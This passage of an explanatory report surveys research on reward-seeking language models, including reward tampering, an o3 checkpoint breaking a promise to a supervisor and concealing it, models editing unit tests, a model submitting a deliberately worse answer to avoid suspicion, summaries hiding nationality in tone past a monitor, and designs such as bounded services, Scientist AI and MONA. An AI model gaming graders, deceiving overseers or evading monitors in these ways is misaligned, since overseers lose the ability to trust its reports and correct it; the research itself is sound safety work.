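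Early work looked for the most blatant evidence, a model that tampers with its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with users' political opinions to editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. They then gave the model access, for the first time, to code that computed its reward.

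The model trained on the whole series rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials it also altered tests that might have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward function in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

Turner counts the low rate as support for the prediction that trained systems will not primarily value reward. It is some support, since the model had been repeatedly rewarded for gaming and still almost always left the reward function alone. But the 2024 model may often have missed the opportunity to tamper, and the experiment could detect only tampering. It would not have detected a model that chose every action for the sake of reward but saw no need to change the code.

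### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looks for this less conspicuous kind of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues consider a model more reward-seeking the more its beliefs about its grader's preferences shape what it does. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

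One experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and models sometimes follow it. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training noticed the conflict and answered 4.

Other models recognized the setup as a test. One was GPT-5.5, which wrote its code the way the user liked when the grader and user conflicted. Another model reasoned that it should choose the users because graders would reward that choice. It gave the answer an honest model would give, but for the reward-seeking reason the test was supposed to detect.

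So the researchers trained the belief into the model instead. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos, textbooks and other documents written as though a false claim were true. Stewart Slocum and co-workers had earlier found that models treat claims implanted this way much like real knowledge, applying them in related tasks and defending them when questioned. In the new study, each implanted belief took about 4,600 documents. The documents described only what people or graders prefer, never how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

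Most of the beliefs concerned trivial points of Python style: whether to build a list with a loop or a comprehension (a one-line shorthand), whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. None of these choices is right or wrong, so a change in style should show whose preferences the model is trying to satisfy.

The method failed in preliminary experiments, when the researchers implanted one party's preference at a time. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

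They therefore made two copies of each model and taught each copy two opposed preferences. One copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will write more comprehensions than the second. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU regulation, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

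### The log-odds gap

Write R₁ for the share of programs that use comprehensions when the model believes the grader wants them, and R₂ for the share when it believes the grader wants loops. The simplest measure is R₁ − R₂. But if a model already uses comprehensions 95% of the time, that difference has little room to grow even if the model cares a great deal about its grader. The study therefore mostly compares log-odds:

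gap = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the other party. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 on this scale, while a rise from 95% to 99% counts as 1.65. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it before calculating each share. For example, if all 300 programs use comprehensions, R is 301/302 and the log-odds are 5.7.

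Estimates become very uncertain for features that rarely appear. In one set of tests, a model almost never wrote graceful error handling, so the uncertainty was too large for the result to mean much.

### Models with known targets

To test whether the gap measures what it is supposed to, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to be sycophantic, one to the grader, one to the user and one to OpenAI's leadership. For each, they instructed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to act on behalf of the chosen party in a workspace full of documents that expressed conflicting preferences. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the party looked like its own goal, and trained it on the edited runs.

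On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. Swapping the grader-pleasing model's beliefs about the grader and users changed its use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The method also worked in most of the longer tests, except with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets.

The researchers blame that model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well on it. This is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users. A harder problem is that all three models learned from fairly few examples, so the preferences they learned may be shallow. A method that can detect a shallow, recently taught preference may still miss one that long training has built up in a different form.

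### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from a reinforcement-learning run for o3. OpenAI ran this training to improve the model's capabilities and gave these checkpoints no safety training. They are not the publicly released o3, so their behaviour is not an estimate of how that model behaves.

The four parties form six pairs. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained a separate model for every combination of pair, style choice and direction of the belief. With three style choices and two directions, this made 36 models per checkpoint and 144 in all. They ran the models on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets involved a moral choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, because the researchers suspected that ambiguous situations make a model reason more about what is being graded.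 They scored only the style of the code in these tasks.

The average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones against all three other parties. The gaps between pairs without a grader, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The grader's gap grew most clearly on short Python problems and on a task about broken promises. It grew less on ordinary programming exercises and on coding mixed with ethical dilemmas, where the change was uncertain or slightly negative against some of the other parties. The researchers don't know what causes this pattern.

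The later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing documents, and the flat lines for the other pairs do not rule this out. A model that favours neither users nor leadership will show no gap between them, however well it remembers what each prefers, but if it has always leaned slightly towards graders, remembering their preferences better will widen that gap. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gives later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that none of the alternatives adequately accounts for the rise.

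The documents also differ in plausibility, since it is easier to believe that an automatic grader checks quotation marks than that a company's executives care about them. A model might give the second claim less weight, which could exaggerate how far any one checkpoint favours the grader. This is less likely to explain a change between checkpoints, because all the checkpoints were trained on the same documents.

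The trend also comes from a single training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. The comparison covers only the parties that the researchers chose. Something they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than any of those parties.

### A promise to a supervisor

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the study also measured honesty, using documents about agents that could finish a job only by secretly breaking a rule. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the job at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the job done.

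In the test, a supervisor asks the model to promise never to use a certain file-editing tool. The model then finds that it cannot complete its coding task without that tool. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

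Believing that the grader rewards task completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that an honest report would fail them. It promised not to use the tool, used it, and didn't tell the supervisor.

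The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. They had a larger effect in the other direction. The model usually broke its promises, but it mostly kept them after learning that its grader valued honesty, even though it also believed that the company's leadership wanted the job done. A model committed to honesty would have rarely broken its promises in either column, and a model loyal to the leadership would have shown the reverse of the observed pattern.

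On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because reading so much about honesty made it more salient to the model. Comparing the two copies largely controls for this effect. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader made a small difference early in training and a large one later.

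If this result holds more widely, alignment tests are less reliable than they appear. A model like the late checkpoint would pass an honesty test whenever it inferred that someone was grading honesty. Training might not fix this, because a model punished for lying could learn to avoid lying only where graders would object to it. An earlier study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues gives this concern some preliminary support, since their alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

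The effect of safety training on this result is unknown. A commenter on Højmark and colleagues' post expected it to strengthen the preferences of OpenAI's leadership, but pointed out that gpt-oss-120b had received safety training and still leaned towards the grader. The lack of safety training may well explain the size of the effect in the late checkpoint, but it seems that models with such training can still show a weaker version.

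### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that it had trained on programming problems until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in training the models, so the models served as an independent check on the method.

On short Python problems, the average difference in how often the model used comprehensions, always in the direction the grader favoured, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 points to 15. This fits the earlier impression of Redwood's researchers that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

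The implanted documents never mentioned editing tests. If the gpt-oss model had learned only a narrow trick for getting past unit tests, that would not explain why it began matching its quotation marks to a grader's preference. Its training therefore seems to have taught it something more general about satisfying graders. This doesn't always happen to the same degree. The Kimi model also cheated by editing tests, but its programming style depended much less on what it believed the grader preferred.

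Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could measure the gap during training. A sudden rise might mean that a grader had begun to reward something the model recognised as unintended. Nobody has yet shown that developers would see the rise early enough for it to be useful.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt, made during a course in AI safety research, to reproduce the study with Olmo 3, a family of open models. According to its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 published the whole development process along with the finished models, including a way to trace results back to the training data. Outsiders can therefore compare the model just before and just after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores answers with automatic checks. They can't make this comparison with most leading models.

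vigji taught Olmo checkpoints from both points, through synthetic documents, what the grader prefers and what some other party prefers. If reinforcement learning had made Olmo a reward-seeker, the later checkpoint should have sided with the grader more. It did not, and the post's title answers its own question with "No".

One possible reason is that Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much smaller and less varied than OpenAI's. The toy calculation in the previous section suggested that seeking reward becomes a better general strategy as a model trains in more kinds of environment, so a short or narrow run might do little to encourage reward seeking. The models had also been trained differently before this stage. Olmo had already learned from example answers and from human or AI preferences between answers, which may have strengthened other motives.

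The measurement may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the recipe doesn't work on it. A model may recall an implanted fact when asked directly but not while writing a program. Even the Kimi model, which is known to cheat, produced a fairly small gap.

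vigji published adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and so apparently did not retrain the whole network. The researchers retrained the whole network for the o3 checkpoints. This difference is probably less important, because the method worked well on gpt-oss-120b, where the researchers also used adapters.

Researchers could check the test by deliberately training Olmo to please its grader and then running the test again. If it detected the planted motive, its failure to find one in ordinary Olmo would be much stronger evidence that ordinary Olmo has no such motive. vigji has released the code, documents and results, so others could try this. Until someone does, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces reward-seeking. It provides little evidence about whether the o3 result was mistaken.

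Reinforcement learning does seem to affect Olmo in a related way. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence through Training of Olmo 3* tracks how often the model writes that it might be being tested. It almost never did so during its initial training on documents. Learning from example answers made such remarks more common, tuning on preferences made them rare again, and reinforcement learning brought them back. Of two otherwise identical versions, the one with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning made them roughly twice as often. Evidently, a model can become more suspicious that it is being tested without becoming more inclined to do what a grader likes.

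### What models write about graders

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to collect. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied reasoning about feedback and oversight that goes beyond the scenario in the prompt. According to Højmark and colleagues, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that such reasoning increased over the o3 training run. They also found that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards, and that the reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to what the model finally does.

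Højmark and colleagues counted both reasoning and actions in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model therefore took such an action without explicitly reasoning about the grader. One checkpoint found a grading script in its workspace that checked for a certain pattern, and added unrelated code to match it.

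A model's mention of reward is also hard to interpret. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems talk. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. The belief-changing experiment can rule out loose talk, because loose talk would not make a model change its quotation marks when its grader's preference changed. But it can't show whether the model wants reward as a means or for its own sake.

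Anthropic has published examples from its models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new releases. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their answers to it. In an incident Anthropic described in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that sought only the highest score would have submitted the perfect solution, unless it expected someone to throw out the result. The model seems to have considered how a person would judge its work, which fits the broader idea of a fitness-seeker better than a narrow interest in reward.

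### Awareness that models don't write down

Researchers can also check a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, for signs that it is aware of a grader. An activation monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 detected such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Anthropic looked more closely at Claude Fable 5, according to the system card quoted by a commenter on Højmark and colleagues' post. The researchers used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language, and checked its output with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. Unspoken awareness of a grader was common in some coding environments, especially those where a model could easily exploit the grader. This awareness usually looked like a passive belief that somebody would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed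 to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader.

To test whether the model's awareness of being graded affects its behaviour, the researchers suppressed that awareness by altering the model's activations while it worked. The model then did less of three things that graders seemed to encourage, and its reward fell. The changes were mainly in style and presentation, and some involved habits that people had little reason to want. The researchers saw no serious increase in bad behaviour, though one might have expected an increase if avoiding a bad score were the model's only reason to behave well.

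Grader awareness was also weaker in ordinary use than in training, which is mildly reassuring but also means that the model distinguishes the two situations. When the researchers made the training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed a good deal, while grader awareness fell only modestly, if at all. So those habits must have other causes too.

These findings fit the trend in o3, but they measure something different. In the companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe them as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know there will be an exam and still study out of interest in the subject.

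### Cheating in 2026

Models were still cheating on tests in 2026, and some were doing it more. In June, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's hidden tests.

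How often a model is caught cheating depends on the tasks and on how hard the testers look, and it doesn't reveal the model's motive. Attempts to find out what is in a hidden test suite are better evidence of motive, because they have little point unless the model expects those tests to decide its score. But they don't show whether the model wants the score or believes, as many students do, that passing the tests is the task.

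### Turner's predictions

Turner argues that such reports describe specification gaming, which doesn't require a model to care about reward. Reward optimisation, by contrast, means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. On this view, almost everything called reward hacking in language models is specification gaming, and is little evidence about whether the models optimise reward.

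To make the claim testable, Turner published two questions with criteria for settling them, and predicts that the answer to both will be no. The answer to the first is yes if a credible published result shows a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in diverse kinds of task.
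2. It came to do so through standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, by changing the reward function or stored values, say, or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second question is whether the behaviour comes from something other than imitation. Language models are trained on many stories in which clever AI systems crave reward, and a model might imitate those characters. The answer is therefore yes only if the answer to the first question is yes and there is also evidence against imitation. Such evidence could be that the behaviour appears in a model never trained on text about AI, that it persists after the stereotype is removed from a model, or that a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

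None of the experiments described here meets the first set of conditions. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to complete the task, so the result does not show it choosing reward over the task. The style experiments do not show this either, because the code can work with either kind of quotation mark. The model that answered 4 when asked for an odd number did give up the task for reward, but that is one transcript the researchers picked out. The models also did not try to change how their reward was calculated in any of these cases.

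Redwood's cheating models come closer. They edited the tests that decided their reward, which is tampering under this report's definition, and they learned to do it through reinforcement learning. But nobody has offered them a wide range of clear choices between reward and the task. It is also debatable whether training on problems with editable tests is standard. The same question about standard training applies to the model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained on hackable environments. That model stole an answer key, which improves the score without altering the grader.

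Turner's prediction therefore stands, but the evidence gives less support to the broader impression that reward matters little to trained models. Turner noted in 2025 that there were no experiments on reward optimisation without tampering, and that nobody knew how to test reliably why a model had acted as it did. Højmark and colleagues made a serious attempt at such a test, and in the o3 run they found that behaviour depended more and more on beliefs about reward.

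The first problem in Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* is whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. The strongest reason to think it does applies to a model that pleases its overseers now in order to achieve something else later. Training such a model might change its beliefs about its overseers but not its values. The list suggests that current reward-seeking models probably seek approval for its own sake instead.

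Turner's third condition makes the prediction easier to check, but also narrower than many readers will assume. If a model lied, broke promises and ignored its users whenever it thought the grader would approve, but never interfered with the grader, the answer to both questions would still be no.

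## How AI could be built as bounded services

The experiments leave open whether training will usually produce systems that pursue reward. Comprehensive AI Services, a design Eric Drexler published in 2019, relies only on the weaker claim that developers can train a very capable system without giving it lasting goals of its own. If so, they could build advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a limited task, instead of as one agent pursuing its goals in the world.

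### Automating the research

Drexler starts with the tasks of AI research, such as choosing network designs, writing training code, running experiments and comparing the results. People perform these tasks, so if AI gradually takes over human tasks, it will take over these too, and each improvement will speed up the next. One system might search for better network designs while another tests them, and the results go into new products. No system has to modify itself in this account, whereas writers on AI risk often imagine the feedback as a single agent that repeatedly rewrites itself.

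General intelligence is then a property of the whole collection of services. If a user needs something that no existing service provides, development services interpret the request, ask questions, and suggest ways to meet it, then build and test a new system. The services are called "comprehensive" because they include developing new services.

Developing a service is separate from providing it. A translation system takes in text and puts out text, and it runs without the machinery that trained it. Its developers can test a fixed version before release, collect errors from every copy in use, and train a better version centrally. Self-driving cars could work the same way. Their developers would learn from millions of miles of driving a day, while the software in each car would not change on the road.

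Drexler argues that AI already advances through increasingly automated research, that its products perform particular tasks, and that this pattern could continue without a break up to superintelligent performance. He recommends that developers keep to this pattern deliberately and have services compete with and criticise one another. He thinks developers will accept safety advice more readily if it fits what they already do. But they could still ignore the advice even if he is right about how AI develops, and he warns that advanced services would also make dangerous agents easier to build.

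Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one large language model can translate, summarise and write code. Developers still adapt such models to particular jobs with prompts and further training, so a general model can provide a specialised service. The limits on that service then come from how people use the model, because its abilities extend well beyond the job.

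### Whether limited tasks remove the reasons to seek power

The case for building AI as bounded services relies on the claim that reward is not utility. If every trained system planned to maximise reward for as long as it could, like AIXI, then dividing work among a thousand services would produce a thousand agents with reasons to seize their reward channels. But if reward only guides training, a system trained to translate may just translate, without trying to control its reward.

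Drexler supports this using two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with many different final goals would share intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, protecting their final goals from change and acquiring resources. People often combine these ideas to argue that a superintelligent system would seek power whatever its final goal. Drexler replies that if intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve the goal of translating one sentence. A system can achieve that goal within seconds, and surviving until tomorrow would not help it do so. Bostrom's own argument covers only agents whose final goals concern the future.

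A system with a limited task can still need broad knowledge. A good translator of chemistry textbooks has to know some chemistry, and one that could translate anything would also need to know about history, law and sport. It can use all of that knowledge to choose words. Drexler adds that the same understanding could be extremely dangerous if an autonomous corporation used it to maximise its profits.

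The argument shows that highly capable systems with limited goals are possible, but it is harder to determine how limited the goals must be. Drexler repeats an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a system with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. So a task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject.

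Suppose a planning system expects to score 0.90 on a design task with the computer it has, and 0.91 with a second one. If its objective is the score alone, it does better with the second computer. If the objective also subtracts 0.02 for each extra computer, it does better without it. But the penalty applies only to computers that somebody tracks. If the system could take over an untracked computer, it would gain 0.01 by doing so.

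Suppose the same system now has an hour to finish, with a 5% chance that an operator switches it off first, for a score of 0. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. If it can disable the switch and doing so lowers quality by 0.01, it gets 0.89. The system therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off during the hour, even though the deadline removes any reason to keep running into the next day. A translation program that can only return text has no way to disable the switch. Drexler's argument is therefore strong for short tasks with few available actions, and much weaker for an agent that works for days with access to the internet.

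A system may also perform a limited task for the sake of an unlimited goal. For example, the schemers of the behavioural selection model would translate well in order to stay in use. Drexler answers that developers optimise services for speed and cost, which should remove planning unrelated to the task. This pressure is real, but it may be too weak to matter in a long coding task, where a few sentences of reasoning about how to stay in use add little time or expense.

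Drexler accepts that the collection as a whole would tend to gather resources and improve its technology, as the world economy does. The report calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. They come from many local incentives, without a central planner. For example, developers scrap software that breaks itself.

### Designing a bridge

Engineering design is a demanding test of the idea, because a good design system needs the very abilities that worry people. It has to model the world, make plans and talk to human beings, and Bostrom warned that a system which only answers questions might use its answers to recruit people as unwitting tools. Drexler divides the work into stages. Applied to a town that wants a footbridge, they look roughly like this:

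| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turn talk and sketches into an informal description | What the town wants from the bridge |
| Specification | Turn the description into requirements for load, cost and materials | Whether the requirements capture what they meant |
| Search | Propose designs, simulate them and score them | Usually nothing |
| Review | Compare competing designs and report risks and ways they could fail | Which design to build, if any |
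| Use | Monitor the bridge and record problems for later designs | Whether to repair, alter or close it |

The search stage can also draw on a shared library of earlier designs, and separate development services upgrade the tools. None of these services has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. The service that proposes designs is finished when it hands them over, whether or not the town builds anything. People take part in most stages because designing a bridge includes finding out what the client wants.

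A single agent that designed bridges would have to take all the same steps. Drexler argues that combining the steps in one opaque system hides them without removing them.

The arrangement does not prevent specification gaming. Suppose the search tries 10,000 designs, and 100 of them leave out the bracing, which makes them much cheaper but weak in high wind. If the simulator misses that weakness, the top-scoring design will almost certainly be one of those 100. This can happen without any service having a hidden motive. A second simulator with different errors would help, as would an engineer who asks why the winning design is so cheap. Drexler concedes that systems that give people what they think they want can still do great harm.

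### Models of human approval

No town council will think to list everything it cares about. Drexler therefore suggests training models to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. Such a model might predict that people would object to a proposed bridge because it would shade a playground, even if the specification doesn't mention the playground. The idea draws on a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that nearly everything written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, novels, court records and advice columns would supply training data, and developers could invite the public to invent cases that fool the model.

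Predicting approval from recorded opinions resembles treating reward as evidence, since the opinions are evidence about what people want. But the approval model only has to predict opinions, and another service or a person uses the predictions. Drexler also wants to keep the model separate from the systems it evaluates, so that they cannot alter it in their favor.

An approval model predicts whether people would approve of an outcome described to it. If no simulation predicts that the bridge will cause flooding, the model can't take the flooding into account. Such a model is most useful against plans whose intended steps are bad. One standard worry is that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. A model trained on ordinary human writing would predict strong disapproval of both, and today's language models can already make predictions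 of this kind. Approval is harder to model when people disagree. Drexler expects it to be fairly simple to model for self-driving cars and perhaps intractable for decisions that affect a whole society.

The model can also help identify when to ask people what they want. Drexler expects it to predict whether people will care about something more reliably than whether they will approve of it. If it predicts that residents will care about cutting down an old tree but can't predict whether they will approve, the design service should ask them.

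### Advice that gains nothing from being accepted

People make the final choices in this design, so a service that manipulated them would defeat its purpose. Drexler argues that the objective for an advisory service can remove the incentive to manipulate. Let p be the probability that a client follows the advice and V the expected value of the result if the client does, and count the result as 0 if the client ignores it. An advisor optimised for results maximises

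p × V

Suppose a plan is worth 10 and half of all clients follow it when they hear an honest account. If the advisor is scored by the average value clients get, it scores 5. If exaggerating the benefits persuades 90% to follow the plan, the advisor scores 9, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If the advice is instead scored by V, the value it would have if followed, the honest and exaggerated accounts both score 10, and the advisor gains nothing by persuading more people.

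This removes a reason to deceive without adding a reason to be honest, so developers would still have to check separately whether the stated costs and risks are accurate. V is also hard to measure. Suppose an exercise plan is worth 10 to fit clients and 2 to frail ones, with equal numbers of each. If everyone follows it, the average result is 6. If developers measure results only among clients who chose to follow the plan, an advisor can raise its score to 10 by wording the plan so that frail clients turn it down. To prevent this, developers have to base the score on an estimate of what would happen if any given client followed the advice, for example from trials that assign clients to plans at random.

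Drexler suggests that advisors should offer several options with different benefits, drawbacks and risks, because people's preferences often don't reduce to a single number. Competition may work against this, because if developers succeed by attracting users, they may select advice for its appeal, much as news sites select stories that spread, whether or not they are true.

### Open agencies

In 2023 Drexler reworked the design around large language models under the name "open agency". The proposal is for consequential tasks in which AI systems plan and act with guidance from people. Some models generate varied plans and others criticise them. People choose among the plans, and separate agents carry out the parts, each with its own budget and schedule.

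Comprehensive AI Services describes a whole technology, including the research that produces it, whereas an open agency is a way to organise one large undertaking. The components of an open agency may be very general models, so each gets only the information and actions that its role requires. For the footbridge, one copy of a model could propose designs and another could look for faults, with neither able to spend the town's money. This makes alignment easier in one respect, because a model only has to behave acceptably in a known role, not in every situation that a user of a public chatbot might create.

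The plan is also a document that people and other models can examine, whereas a single agent could keep its real plan to itself. Examining the plan helps only if they can tell what each step is for, and a very capable planner might propose steps whose purpose nobody else understands.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to go further and build a system that has no goals and only answers questions. Bengio, Michael Cohen (who made the argument about the magic box) and others described this system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and called it Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other combines the theories, weighted by how probable they are, and answers questions with probabilities.

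Scientist AI could be used as a guardrail on other systems. Suppose an AI agent is about to run a program, and Scientist AI gives a 90% probability to a theory under which the program is harmless and 10% to one under which it has a 30% chance of doing serious damage. The overall risk of serious damage is 3%, so if the developers have set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the program. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would let it run.

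Drexler's design allows agents with limited tasks, while Scientist AI is meant not to be an agent at all. Training a system to predict does not by itself prevent it from being an agent. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box because it chose actions that would make its later predictions more accurate. Bengio's team plans to avoid this problem by training the system on how well its theories explain existing data, so that it gains nothing from the effects of its answers. Whether a very large network trained this way would stay free of goals is an empirical question, and the 2025 paper is a research plan, so it offers no complete system to test. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop such a system.

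### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the agent and change how reinforcement learning trains it. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training credits each action with the return from that point on. MONA credits an action only with its own reward and a rating from an overseer:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The rating is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, so the agent can learn to take actions that help later, provided the overseer can see why they would. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies is already close to this.

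Ordinary training credits the cleaning robot's steps to fetch the picture with all the reward that follows once the picture is over the lens. Under MONA, those steps bring no reward by themselves, and an overseer who wants a tidy room has no reason to approve of them. But if the robot were already holding the picture, covering the lens would bring reward immediately, and MONA would not remove that incentive. The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which the high return requires at least two steps.

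They tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem, and this grade counted a tenth as much as the score for passing. If a varied set of tests earns 0.1 and the code then passes 60% of them, the total is 0.7. Ten copies of one easy test also earn 0.1, but the code passes them all, so the total is 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favours the easy test, whereas MONA gives the test-writing step 0.1 in either case.

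After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was asked for a program to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA's models scored lower on the reward used in training but higher on tests that the researchers had held back.

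In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA's models scored about 0.4 and the ordinarily trained models scored well above it, although a monitor looking for references to nationality found almost none in either group.

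Those models had learned to pass on nationality through tone. For two applications that differed only in nationality, one summary described the Welsh applicant's expenses as "resulting in a very low debt-to-income ratio", while the other warned that the English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and kept everything else the same, the ordinarily trained models did much worse, while the models trained with MONA were unaffected. In one run, the researchers had accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. It probably already avoided the subject before this training began, so a penalty isn't the only thing that can lead a model to conceal its reasons.

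The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is close to the cleaning robot. On a 4 × 4 grid, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view with a box and then push in both. Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the second box is always worth the trouble. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took these final rates from the data that the MONA team released:

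| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To test whether MONA works even when an agent already knows the trick, Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and training removed the habit. The near-perfect result depends on an easy source of approval, because the researchers computed the ratings from a policy that already did the task correctly. When they added noise to the ratings, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

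Heath replaced the perfect ratings with ratings from a trained classifier. The best run never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the result mostly reflects an agent that had not yet learned much. It is still unclear whether a learned overseer can be good enough.

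### What the overseer must not see

The protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the ratings. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting score as approval. The hidden signals came back, because a slanted summary pushed the fixed model towards the answer that scored well. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the overseer should judge whether an action looks sensible, without using what happened afterwards. When an agent can make bad results look good, rating it by results rewards the deception, even though knowing the results usually improves a judgement.

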